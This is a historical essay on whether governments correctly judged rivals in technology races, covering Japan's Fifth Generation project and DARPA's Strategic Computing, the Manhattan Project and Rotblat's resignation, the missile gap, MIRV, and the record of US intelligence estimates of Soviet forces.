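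The European Community launched its own programme, ESPRIT, in 1984 to pay for joint research by companies and universities in different countries. Philip Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London, says the European delegations to Tokyo concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research, and that its project could make it the world leader in computer products. His *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* presents both ESPRIT and Britain's Alvey programme as responses. He was contributing to an evaluation that counted the project's influence abroad as a success, so he may have overstated that influence. The dates fit his account, at least for Britain. But the first conclusion expressed admiration, and a government could copy Japan's methods without believing it was in a race.

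### Did fear of Japan cause Strategic Computing?

The largest American response was DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA commissioned a history of the programme from Roland and Shiman but later withdrew the funding, and they never got full access to DARPA's records. They still found enough evidence to show that the programme's founders wanted it before they had heard of the Japanese plan.

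Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had made a larger budget a condition of taking the job in 1979. He believed that computers would transform society and that chips, parallel machines and artificial intelligence were ready for major advances. By 1982 his office had $82 million a year, about twice what the Japanese project averaged, but he wanted much more. Robert Cooper became DARPA's director in July 1981 and asked his staff for new ideas. Cooper received Kahn's proposal that autumn, just as MITI was announcing its own.

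Two early drafts suggest that Kahn used Japan mainly to justify the programme. In the September 1982 draft, he asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years and gave Japanese competition as the reason. He wrote that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose artificial intelligence, which he called "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". In the May 1983 draft, he replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the rival and added more military uses, but he still proposed work on better chips, parallel machines and artificial intelligence. Because he changed the rival and kept the same research, fear of either country is unlikely to have been his main reason for proposing it.

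Cooper and Kahn also went to Japan, and came back believing the Japanese were far behind and had taken the wrong technical path. Cooper later told the historians, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." He said he had gone there to collect material for this argument, and that he used it "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. The Japanese project had disappointed by the time of the interview, so Cooper had a reason to say he had never been fooled, but the change of rival between the two drafts makes his story easier to believe.

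Some of the people who funded the programme were more worried. Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, took the Japanese project seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". Cooper was asking for $50 million for the first year, and Battista told him to spend substantially more. President Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December 1983.

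Roland and Shiman conclude that the argument about Japan did more than any other to win over Congress, although Kahn and Cooper believed it least. Roland and Shiman think it futile to guess whether the programme would have happened without that argument, but some of it probably would have. Reagan was already raising military research spending steeply, DARPA had an excellent reputation in Congress, and the plan offered something to each service. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists a computer assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. Fear of Japan probably accounted for some of the programme's funding, though it was not the source of the idea. MCC is a better example of a speed-up that fear itself started, because its founders were spending their own companies' money and had no legislature to persuade.

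### An error about the value of the prize

The Japanese project existed, and its managers hid little about it. In October 1985 ICOT's management committee toured Britain to return a visit by people from the Alvey programme, according to Hansard. Western observers overestimated Japan's pace when they thought it might soon build machines with human intelligence. But they would have been wrong about the danger even if ICOT had met every hardware target, because few customers wanted a fast logic machine.

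The more important mistake was therefore about the value of getting the technology first. An actor can correctly see that a rival is pursuing a technology but wrongly believe that whoever gets it first will gain a decisive advantage. Spies cannot correct this mistake by counting the rival's laboratories, and if the rival shares the mistake, as MITI did, even its secret papers will seem to confirm the fear. The West needed a better forecast of computing itself, and some of today's claims about China and artificial intelligence likewise need a better forecast of the technology.

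Two members of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, made better forecasts. The board reviewed Strategic Computing in 1984 and generally approved of it, but Frederick Brooks, who had managed the software for one of IBM's most important computers, and Robert Everett, the president of a defence research company, dissented. Both doubted that artificial intelligence was as ready as DARPA claimed. Brooks wanted the Pentagon to use powerful microcomputers, which companies were already improving for the commercial market. Apple and IBM had put personal computers on sale by 1981, but most professionals despised them. Roland and Shiman write that competition to sell such machines eventually funded far more research than Strategic Computing's billion dollars did.

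The Japanese planners chose well in pursuing parallel processing. Parallel machines became the standard way to build very fast computers, though mostly for scientific calculation and without the logic programming that was supposed to make them intelligent.

### What the money bought

Strategic Computing never produced the promised machine intelligence. Its engineers wrote useful programs for particular tasks but could not turn them into software that would work for any task. Its greatest success was in hardware. When many experts doubted that computers with hundreds or thousands of processors had a future, DARPA paid Intel and Thinking Machines to develop them and supply them to researchers. In May 1991 an Intel computer with 128 processors set a speed record of 8.6 billion calculations a second.

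Even this success was incomplete. In 1993 congressional investigators reported that DARPA had put too much emphasis on hardware, and that the software was still too primitive to make such machines useful. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the next year. By then DARPA had moved the work into a new federal programme for high-speed scientific computing. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were set too early. That seems fair, and it means the fear of Japan helped pay for artificial intelligence research when extra money could not yet achieve many of its goals.

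MCC left less behind for its members. By the 1990s, Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?* asked whether a new chief executive could save the consortium, and MCC stopped operating in 2000. In Europe, the most lasting result was that companies and universities learned to work together. Treleaven writes that they previously had little contact, even within one country. By the end of the Japanese project, his own university was working more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. The Scientist also credits Alvey with attracting leading researchers back to Britain. These benefits are real but hard to measure in money, and Europe could have had them without fearing a Japanese project.

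A mistaken race can be worthwhile if the work it speeds up is useful whatever the rival does. This is much truer of research on parallel computers than of a needless missile. The research also frightened other countries less. Sweden responded to ICOT harmlessly, by founding a computer science institute in 1985. A paper from the mid-1980s, later published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), suggests that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress in computing. Strategic Computing was more contentious because it had a military purpose, and a new association of computer professionals accused it of working towards "killer robots".

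Congress gave DARPA new money for Strategic Computing, so the agency did not have to cut its other computer research. But the money also attracted scientists who might have worked on something else, and Brooks worried about "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no funding, and wonders what might have happened if Strategic Computing had backed networking instead of artificial intelligence. DARPA was unusually well placed to back networking, because it had built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and Kahn had made his name in computer networks before he turned to artificial intelligence.

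## What happened after the belief was shown to be false

Several programmes continued after the fears that had helped to start or speed them up had faded. DARPA kept paying for parallel computers after Americans stopped fearing Japan as much, because scientists had found a use for the machines. The same happened with weapons. The Manhattan Project continued after the Allies learned that Germany had no atomic bomb. The United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although it knew by late 1961 that there was no missile gap. It later put multiple warheads on its missiles, although most of its analysts had decided that one suspected Soviet missile defence was meant to shoot down aircraft. It did cancel its own nuclear-powered bomber, a type of aircraft the Soviet Union was supposedly already flying, but the truth about the Soviet aircraft had little to do with that decision.

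### Why Rotblat left Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in February 1939 that fission might make a bomb possible, but he tried to put the idea out of his mind. When Germany overran Poland that September, he decided that Hitler's enemies needed a bomb so they could threaten to retaliate if Germany used one. He said in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he wanted the weapon only so that nobody would use it. He began experiments in Liverpool under the physicist James Chadwick and joined him at Los Alamos in early 1944.

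What he saw there made him less afraid of Germany. The Americans had enormous resources and factories that nobody was bombing, yet they were far from a bomb, so he thought the Germans were very unlikely to finish first. Like Arthur Compton in 1942, he judged Germany's progress by American work, but he had better grounds because by 1944 he could see how much labour and industry a bomb required.

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, Rotblat also recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, a 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin, he recalled Groves describing this as only one purpose of the project. The milder version is easier to reconcile with Groves's memorandum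 from two months before the dinner, in which Groves still treated a German bomb as a danger to guard against. The remark shocked Rotblat, but according to The New York Review of Books it was not what finally made him leave.

Rotblat left because he learned that Germany had given up on the bomb. According to the New York Review of Books, Chadwick told him about the evidence the Alsos mission had found in Strasbourg. But Rotblat told Sherwin that Chadwick had brought the news in October 1944, before Alsos had that evidence, and he kept to that date when Sherwin questioned it. Although he was recalling a conversation from forty-five years earlier, October is plausible, because British intelligence had reached the same conclusion by the end of 1943 and Chadwick led the British scientists in America.

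Chadwick warned Rotblat that leaving would cause trouble with the Americans. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick dossier and accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had invented conversations for dates when he was elsewhere, and the intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless. He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so colleagues who might have agreed with Rotblat's reasons never heard them. The official explanation was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

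### Why his colleagues stayed

The Nuclear Museum calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. He wrote that colleagues most often told him they stayed out of curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

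He was judging people who had done what he refused to do, but other recollections support what he said about curiosity. In an interview published by Web of Stories, a later colleague of the physicist Richard Feynman remembers him saying that the scientists were too caught up in the work to think of stopping when Germany surrendered. Some of them did think about it. Word and Silence's *week of the bomb wednesday* (2019), a blog post collecting the scientists' remarks, quotes Robert Wilson recalling "a pretty intense discussion" of why they were still making a bomb when the war was virtually won. Wilson had thought he was fighting the Nazis, "not the Japanese particularly", and said long afterwards that he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany was defeated.

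Most of the scientists probably did not know in late 1944 what Rotblat knew. Sherwin told him that the Alsos findings reached Los Alamos only much later. Hans Bethe, who ran the laboratory's theoretical division, and Glenn Seaborg, whose team had first isolated plutonium, told Makhijani that they had expected the first bomb to fall on Germany (*“Always” the Target?*, 1995). Someone who believed this would no longer have needed to deter a German bomb after learning that there was none, but would still have wanted to defeat Germany.

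The lack of resignations in the winter of 1944–45 is therefore weak evidence of how scientists respond to learning that such a belief is false. The lack of resignations after 8 May 1945 is stronger evidence, because by then everyone knew that Germany had surrendered. But the first test was only ten weeks away, and few scientists would have wanted to leave just before finding out whether the bomb worked.

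### From Germany to Japan

The project's leaders considered using the bomb against Japan well before Germany ceased to be a target. On 5 May 1943 the committee that supervised the project discussed where to use the first bomb. It favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, because members thought the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Later that year the project chose to carry the bomb in the B-29, an American aircraft never intended for Europe. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill recorded that they might use the bomb against Japan.

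In April 1945 Groves told Stimson, the war secretary, that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". This overstated how settled the choice had been. The discussion of Truk was brief and came two years before any bomb was ready, and in August 1943 the same committee was still warning that Germany might get a bomb first. Groves later recalled that at the end of December 1944 Roosevelt, worried by a German offensive in Belgium, had asked whether the bomb could be used on Germany as well. Japan seems to have been the likelier target for some time, while fear of Germany determined how fast the work went.

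Work on the atomic bomb sped up after the fear of a German bomb had gone. According to the Department of Energy's *Final Bomb Design*, Los Alamos began to move from research to production in late 1944, just as the Alsos evidence was coming in. James Conant transferred as many scientists as he could from Chicago and Oak Ridge and hired every civilian machinist he could find, while the Army supplied enlisted men. The laboratory settled the design of the uranium bomb in February 1945 and approved that of the plutonium bomb in March. Plutonium began to arrive in quantity in May, the month Germany surrendered. Under DuPont's original production schedule, there would not have been enough for a test until mid-October, but Groves had the company speed up, and the test took place on 16 July.

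Officials also had a political reason to finish. In March 1944 Senator Harry Truman wrote to Stimson that the War Department would be responsible for any waste that a Senate inquiry might have prevented. Jack Madigan, a department official, predicted that if the project succeeded there would be no investigation, and if it failed "they won't investigate anything else". A year later James Byrnes, who directed the war economy, warned Roosevelt that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism". As president, Truman made Byrnes his representative on the committee that advised on using the bomb. Makhijani concludes that by late 1944 the project had its own momentum, and that the truth about Germany "made no difference".

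Learning the truth about Germany could hardly have settled by itself whether to finish the bomb, because Japan was still fighting. An official who believed that the bomb might end the war sooner had a good reason to finish it, and he could hold that reason sincerely even if he also wanted to avoid an embarrassing inquiry. But Rotblat had accepted the work for a very different purpose, which was to deter Germany from using a bomb of its own. He told Makhijani that the scientists had never worried about a Japanese bomb, so an American bomb had nothing to deter in Japan, and the purpose was now to use it.

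By July 1945 it was too late to stop work on the bomb, so Leo Szilárd, who had helped write Einstein's 1939 letter, tried to limit its use. Belfield, in *Are you really in a race?*, describes the petition that Szilárd and about seventy other scientists signed. They wrote that they had begun the work to defend against the Nazis, and asked that Truman decide personally whether to use the bomb, and only after Japan had refused to surrender.

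### A thousand Minutemen

Kennedy made his first missile decisions before he knew that the missile gap did not exist, although his administration already had doubts about it. According to the Arms Control Association article, the gap officially faded in February 1961, when McNamara told reporters at a press briefing that he had found no sign of one. Intelligence estimates still allowed for a substantial Soviet force, and the administration could not rule out that more missiles were on the way. In March, Kennedy asked Congress for money to build Polaris submarines much faster and to double Minuteman production capacity.

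On 21 October, a month after the agencies had sharply cut their estimate, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, made clear in a public speech that the United States was well ahead. Officials could no longer cite a Soviet lead, but the planned number of Minutemen continued to grow. McNamara settled on 1,000 at the end of 1964, and the last entered service in 1967.

The Air Force wanted far more than even 1,000 missiles. Its requests ran into the thousands, and the general in charge of SAC once asked for 10,000. According to an often-told story, White House advisers told Kennedy that 450 missiles would do as well as the 950 McNamara was then proposing. McNamara reportedly agreed, but said that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being murdered. The story fits the political pressures and bargaining between departments that Desmond Ball describes in *Politics and Force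 Levels*.

If the advisers were right, about half the force was built to secure an agreement. The missile gap probably increased the number of missiles needed to secure it. Kennedy had campaigned on closing the gap, and Congress had spent three years hearing that hundreds of Soviet missiles were coming. A senator used to such numbers could find 450 missiles inadequate even if he no longer believed the old forecast. But McNamara may have found it easier to refuse the Air Force because its forecasts had been wrong.

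Kennedy had other reasons for wanting Minuteman. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* connects his support for it with "flexible response", a policy of having options in a crisis besides massive nuclear retaliation. That policy also covered special forces and the Peace Corps, so it cannot explain why the United States needed 1,000 missiles. Minuteman's design is a better reason, because the early Atlas missiles, unlike Minuteman, were slow to fuel and easy to destroy. The Air Force had retired Atlas and the first version of Titan by 1965. The Soviet force was also growing by then. These are good arguments for building Minuteman, but they would also have supported a smaller force.

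Revealing the truth may also have done harm. Belfield argues that Gilpatric's speech humiliated Khrushchev, who had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier. He describes two Soviet nuclear tests, including the largest explosion ever, as the immediate response, and thinks the speech may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The largest test was not a response to the speech, because Khrushchev had announced on 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke, that he would explode a bomb of about that size. The link to Cuba is more plausible. Once Washington had publicly exposed his bluff, Khrushchev had a stronger reason to find a cheap way of threatening the United States, and he already had many shorter-range missiles that could reach it from Cuba.

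### Multiple warheads

In the early 1960s American officials expected the Soviet Union to build thousands of missile interceptors. They later found a large new defensive system near Tallinn, in Estonia, and at other sites, and some analysts thought it could shoot down ballistic missiles. The Pentagon was developing separately aimed warheads, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), partly to overwhelm such defences. A missile carrying several of these warheads takes many more interceptors to stop.

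By 1967 most American analysts thought that the Tallinn system was meant to shoot down aircraft, though some in the armed services disagreed. The United States began flight tests of MIRV in 1968 and deployed Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, in 1970. It still had some reason to prepare for a Soviet missile defence, because the Soviet Union had a real one around Moscow and might have expanded it. In 1972 the two governments signed the treaty that limited missile defences, but the Air Force kept installing Minuteman III until it had 550 in 1975.

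MIRV was useful for reasons that did not depend on Soviet defences. It let the Air Force attack more targets without exceeding McNamara's limit of 1,000 missiles, and with better accuracy the extra warheads could threaten Soviet silos. Some officials also argued that the Soviet Union might one day convert the Tallinn interceptors for use against missiles, which better photographs of the existing system could not disprove.

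The best time to reconsider MIRV was probably 1972, when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had removed most of the original justification for it. By then the United States had MIRV in service and the Soviet Union did not, so giving it up would have meant losing a lead, with no guarantee that Moscow would hold back. Keeping it also turned out to have a disadvantage, because the Soviet Union began deploying its own version in 1974 on larger missiles, which led to American fears of a "window of vulnerability".

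### The nuclear-powered bomber

The Air Force began work on nuclear-powered aircraft in 1946. A reactor could in principle keep a bomber in the air for days without refuelling, but the crew needed extremely heavy shielding from its radiation. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was already flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber and printed pictures of it. Supporters of the American project warned that the Soviets were three to five years ahead and would increase their lead unless the United States pressed on.

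The aircraft in the pictures was the M-50, an ordinary jet bomber that never entered service. President Eisenhower said that month that no intelligence supported the report. The Soviet Union did have a nuclear aircraft project, but its test aircraft did not fly with a reactor until years later, so this was a pace error. The report still helped keep the American project funded for a time.

Kennedy cancelled the project, which a false alarm had helped to sustain, on 28 March 1961. It had taken about fifteen years and $1 billion, and he told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect. In the same message he asked Congress to speed up and expand the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes.

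### What was different about the bomber

| Programme | When officials had good evidence of the truth | How close it was to working | Other ways to do the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | late 1944 | about eight months from its first test | conventional bombing, blockade or invasion of Japan |
| Minuteman | September 1961 | already flying, and in service a year later | Polaris submarines and bombers |
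| MIRV | about 1967, for Tallinn | a year from its first flight test | decoys or more missiles |
| Nuclear-powered bomber | December 1958 | no useful aircraft in sight | missiles and ordinary bombers |

The bomber was the only one of the four that still had no prospect of working soon, which helps explain its cancellation. Substitutes alone cannot explain it, since Minuteman had them too. But the Air Force had little reason to fight hard for an aircraft that might never be useful when it could choose a missile that already flew. Determined supporters in Congress had kept the project alive through years of disappointing results, but they lost when a new president wanted the money for weapons he could deploy.

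If this explanation is right, learning the truth about a rival is unlikely to end a programme that is close to success. Its supporters can find another use for the technology, and they need only show that the new use justifies the remaining cost. This argument is often reasonable. By late 1944 the Americans had already built the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and stopping would not have recovered the money. Using a bomb against Japan might not have justified spending $2 billion, but it could still have justified the cost of the last few months' work.

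By the same reasoning, information is much more valuable early than late. If the Americans had learned the truth about Germany in early 1942, they would have needed another purpose to justify nearly the whole cost of the bomb, but by the time Chadwick spoke to Rotblat, they had to justify only the cost of finishing it.

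## How often beliefs about races have been right

Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) draws lessons from two case studies of overestimated rivals. Stefan Schubert, a reader, objected that two cases could not establish a pattern. Belfield had also mentioned underestimates, such as an American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but he ignored them when he drew his lessons. Schubert suggested looking at all the relevant cases to see whether people generally overestimate their enemies.

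Belfield replied that he had not claimed a pattern. He agreed that his post would be inadequate evidence for one, since he had relied mainly on two books and a critic could say he had picked his cases by their outcome. He had wanted to give readers, especially AI researchers who knew little history, a cautionary tale to remember if they ever felt they had to join a race. He told another commenter that there were reasons to expect overestimates to be more common, but that the question was open and he hoped somebody would study it.

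The reply is fair, because one case is enough to show that a mistake is possible, and it is sensible to check whether a rival exists however often such fears come true. But someone deciding how far to trust a warning needs to know how often similar warnings have been right, and a collection of mistakes can't show that. Even if governments had held a hundred beliefs about technology races and ninety had been correct, a historian could still write a book about the other ten.

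Correct beliefs about rivals are easy to overlook because they embarrass nobody and make poor cautionary tales. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov was right in 1942 that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb, and the German bacteriologist Heinrich Kliewe was right that Germany's enemies were developing biological weapons.

### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

Wohlstetter avoided part of this problem by starting with predictions instead of mistakes. He collected every long-term prediction of Soviet strategic missile and bomber numbers from the statements that American defence secretaries presented to Congress each year from 1962. He then compared each prediction with the number the Soviet Union had deployed by the date in question, up to mid-1972. He left out short-term predictions, which mostly concerned launchers already under construction.

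He found 51 predictions, most of which gave a low and a high figure. The last row of the table shows the midpoint of each range as a share of the true number, averaged over all the predictions for that weapon.

| | ICBMs | Submarine-launched missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 51 |
| Low figure was too high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
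| Midpoint was too high | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| High figure was too high | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Midpoint as a share of the true number | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.77 | |

The ratio of 0.67 for ICBMs makes the forecasts look better than they were, because many of the missiles counted in the final total were already built or under construction when officials made their predictions. Suppose the Soviet Union has 800 missiles built or begun, officials predict 1,000, and the total reaches 1,400. The prediction is 71 percent of the total, but it includes only 200 of the 600 new missiles. When Wohlstetter compared predicted and actual increases in roughly this way, the average fell to 0.33 for ICBMs and 0.47 for submarine-launched missiles.

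Officials were much better at counting the launchers the Soviet Union had already started building than at predicting what it would start next. Their estimates of how many of those launchers would be ready by a given date were, on average, within 3 percent of the true number. They also repeatedly expected the Soviet Union to retire old bombers that it kept flying. Wohlstetter found no sign that the predictions improved with experience, although American intelligence was getting better throughout the period.

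### What the count leaves out

Wohlstetter used budget statements instead of National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) because the secretaries' predictions were precise, the secretaries used them to justify weapons, and the defence secretary had said that his high figures were above the highest in the NIEs. If so, the NIE figures should have been at least as low as his, and the declassified ones were. According to Garthoff, the 1964 NIE's estimate for mid-1970 was 400 to 700 Soviet ICBMs, when the true number was 1,371. Even the Air Force expected no more than 900. According to the Wilson Center, people in the intelligence agencies and the Johnson administration had begun to see these estimates as a problem by the mid-1960s.

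A more serious weakness is that the 51 predictions were not independent. Two defence secretaries made them all, about one country, and probably reused much of their reasoning from year to year. In the 1964 NIE, the agencies said that the Soviet Union would not try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers, and they repeated this for the next four years. One wrong assumption like this could produce dozens of low forecasts.

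The count also treats near misses and large errors alike. In February 1962 officials predicted 350 to 650 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1967. Wohlstetter put the true number at about 570, within the range but above its midpoint of 500, so this reasonably good forecast counts as an underestimate. Garthoff put the number at nearly 700, which would be outside the range.

The starting date matters even more, because the predictions Wohlstetter counted began in 1962, just after the missile gap had embarrassed the people who made such forecasts. If he had started in 1957, his count would have included several years of very large overestimates. His figures refute the claim that Americans always overestimate, but they do not show whether overestimates or underestimates are more common over a longer period.

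### Too few missiles, too much fear of each one

In Wohlstetter's sample, the Soviet force had exceeded the defence secretary's high estimate 42 times out of 51. A March 1979 article in The New York Review of Books named Wohlstetter and argued the reverse, that the Soviet threat had very seldom exceeded the worst case in American estimates. Its author, a former White House adviser to President Eisenhower, was defending the SALT II arms control treaty.

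Wohlstetter had the better evidence about missile numbers. The article concedes that American intelligence significantly underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the late 1960s for several years. Its case is stronger on what Soviet weapons could do. In 1969 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told senators that by about 1975 the Soviet Union's large SS-9 missiles could destroy or disable all but about fifty of America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles. He and the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, based this partly on the claim that each SS-9 carried three warheads that could be aimed separately. The warheads could not be aimed separately, and the Soviet Union did not begin testing ones that could until 1973.

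Officials could therefore predict too few Soviet missiles while exaggerating the danger from each one. In the dispute over the SS-9, however, many intelligence analysts had judged the warheads correctly. The article is better evidence of exaggeration by officials who wanted new weapons than by the analysts.

### From low estimates to high ones

In April 1989 the CIA reviewed its own forecasts of Soviet long-range nuclear forces. Garthoff, who draws on this review, reports that every year from 1974 to 1986 the National Intelligence Estimates overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise these forces. They overestimated the initial deployment of 10 out of 17 new or improved weapons and underestimated only one. In 1972 they predicted a new heavy bomber for 1978, but it did not appear until 1988.

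The agencies' warhead forecasts erred in the opposite direction from the ones Wohlstetter had studied. From 1978 to 1985, even the lowest figure in each year's range was higher than the number of warheads the Soviet Union deployed. The agencies also thought that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year after 1976, until CIA analysts found in 1982 that the true rate was about 2 percent and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown.

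Anyone who concluded from Wohlstetter's articles in 1974 that American estimates were usually too low would have been misled for the next twelve years. The shift away from underestimates fits his own idea that forecasters swing to the opposite extreme after a public mistake. Garthoff thinks the low forecasts of the 1960s made the agencies more worried about Soviet forces in the 1970s. He suggests they may have overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles in the late 1970s partly because they had underestimated it a few years earlier.

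Estimates could also be too high for one weapon and too low for another in the same year. In 1954 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have about 700 medium-range jet bombers by 1958, but by 1960 it had more than twice that many. They also expected it to have as many as 850 tanker aircraft by 1959 to refuel its bombers on the way to America, but it never acquired more than about 70. In early 1960 the agencies predicted far too many Soviet ICBMs, yet they expected the Soviet Union to stop at 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles. It built 709. Like Wohlstetter, Garthoff blames mirror-imaging for errors of this kind.

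### Why nobody has a reliable score

In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Smith explains why he gave up trying to score the estimates, which he had helped to draft as a senior member of the Board of National Estimates. He thought most of their judgements were probably correct but too easy to deserve much credit, and he compared counting them all to calculating the batting average of a major league baseball team that had been playing amateurs.

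The important judgements are harder to assess. Sherman Kent, the board's chairman, had tried to fix the meanings of words of probability, with "probable" meaning a chance of about 60 or 65 percent. If an event that analysts called probable does not happen, they may still have been right about the odds. The event may even have failed to happen because the United States acted on the estimate. Other judgements predicted how a rival would respond to a step that the United States never took.

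Smith's best example is the September 1962 estimate of whether the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba. It did not even call this improbable, but its wording was so hesitant and laboured that readers thought it had. Robert Kennedy later wrote that it had ruled the missiles out "without reservation". Smith conceded that the estimate would have to count as wrong, although he could not point to a false sentence in it.

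Grouping forecasts partly overcomes this difficulty. A single forecast with a 60 percent chance cannot be marked right or wrong, but if analysts give each of a hundred separate events a 60 percent chance, about sixty should happen. If only thirty do, the analysts are overestimating the chances. This works only if somebody chooses the forecasts before learning the outcomes. When the CIA looked back at its 1967 estimates five years later, its reviewers left out minor judgements and those that were hard to evaluate, and they admitted in *1967's Estimative Record* that their approach was unavoidably subjective.

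Smith listed the most important new Soviet weapons since 1950 and found that the NIEs had warned of every one, though often with the wrong date. For example, they forecast Soviet jet medium bombers for 1952, but the first arrived in 1954. They also warned of Sputnik, in an NIE of March 1957 which said that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite by the end of that year.

This is impressive, but Smith started with weapons that had appeared, so he could find missed warnings but not false alarms, the opposite fault to that of Belfield's list. An agency that predicted every conceivable Soviet weapon would get a perfect score. According to Garthoff, the NIEs of 1954 to 1956 also substantially overestimated a future Soviet force of aircraft carriers, a mistake that Smith's test could not have caught.

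### The Soviet atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The decade that Belfield mentions was one of several American guesses, and in the summer of 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. American officials knew that the Soviet Union wanted a bomb, so this was a pace error, but they underestimated Soviet progress rather than overestimating it as they did in the missile gap.

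American analysts had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb too late, but within a year they were overestimating the Soviet arsenal. In August 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs it could use against the United States. Garthoff writes that the Soviet Union then had no stockpile of ready weapons.

The Soviet test also reopened an argument about the hydrogen bomb. This weapon gets much of its energy from joining light atoms together and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Several leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, opposed a rush to build one. President Truman overruled them in January 1950, and according to Belfield, they still went on to work on the programme.

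Truman and his advisers feared that the Soviet Union might get the hydrogen bomb first, and they were right that it was trying. Soviet physicists had been working on designs since 1948. The United States set off its first full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a smaller and less advanced one on 12 August 1953. American intelligence analysts were again slow to expect it. In a National Intelligence Estimate of March 1953, they judged that such a test was possible by mid-1955. In another, dated six days after the Soviet test, they wrote that one might take place at any time.

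This was a real race, and the belief that there was one did much to make the United States rush. But the United States was ahead for most of it, so a government can be right that it has a rival and still have more time than it thinks. Soviet work began before Truman's decision, which suggests that the Soviet Union would not have held back if the Americans had.

### The race to the Moon

Few government decisions have a clearer record of being motivated by competition than the American decision to go to the Moon. In April 1961, a week after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, President Kennedy asked his vice-president whether there was any dramatic space project in which the United States could win. In May he proposed landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade.

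The Soviet Union did not approve a programme to land a cosmonaut on the Moon until August 1964. For its first three years, the Apollo programme was competing with a country that was ahead in several kinds of spaceflight but had not committed to a Moon landing. After that, the two countries really were racing to land people on the Moon. The Soviet programme depended on a giant rocket, the N1, which failed on all four of its test flights, two of them before the American landing in July 1969.

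Soviet officials then denied that they had been trying to land people on the Moon, and for years some Western commentators believed them. The Soviet press acknowledged the effort in 1989. A historian writing in 1975 could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that Apollo had no Soviet rival. Judgments of other cases may also change as archives open, especially where the rival had a reason to hide its programme or its failure.

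### The cases side by side

| Case | Documented race belief? | Rival's true state | Speed-up | Did the belief cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British dreadnoughts, 1909 | yes | building more slowly than forecast (pace error) | up to four ships, about a year early | partly |
| Japanese biological weapons, 1930s | no | some other countries had programmes | large | no evidence |
| American atomic bomb, from 1942 | yes | laboratory work only (existence or pace error) | very large | largely, at first |
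| Allied biological weapons, against Germany | yes | no serious offensive programme (existence error) | large | clearly from late 1943 |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | no, expected years later | about to test | none | does not apply |
| American hydrogen bomb, 1950 | yes | working on one (belief correct) | large | largely |
| Bomber gap, 1955–57 | yes | few bombers (pace error) | about $900 million extra | yes |
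| Missile gap, 1957–61 | yes | four launchers in 1961 (pace error) | Polaris and Minuteman sooner | partly |
| Nuclear-powered bomber, 1958 | yes | far from a working aircraft (pace error) | funding continued | partly |
| Moon landing, 1961 | yes | no landing programme until 1964, then a real one | very large | largely |
| Soviet ICBM build-up, 1960s | no, expected to stay small | building faster than forecast | none | does not apply |
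| American multiple warheads, 1960s | yes | small missile defence around Moscow (pace error) | new warheads from 1970 | partly |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1971 | partly | American programme had ended (existence error) | very large | probably not |
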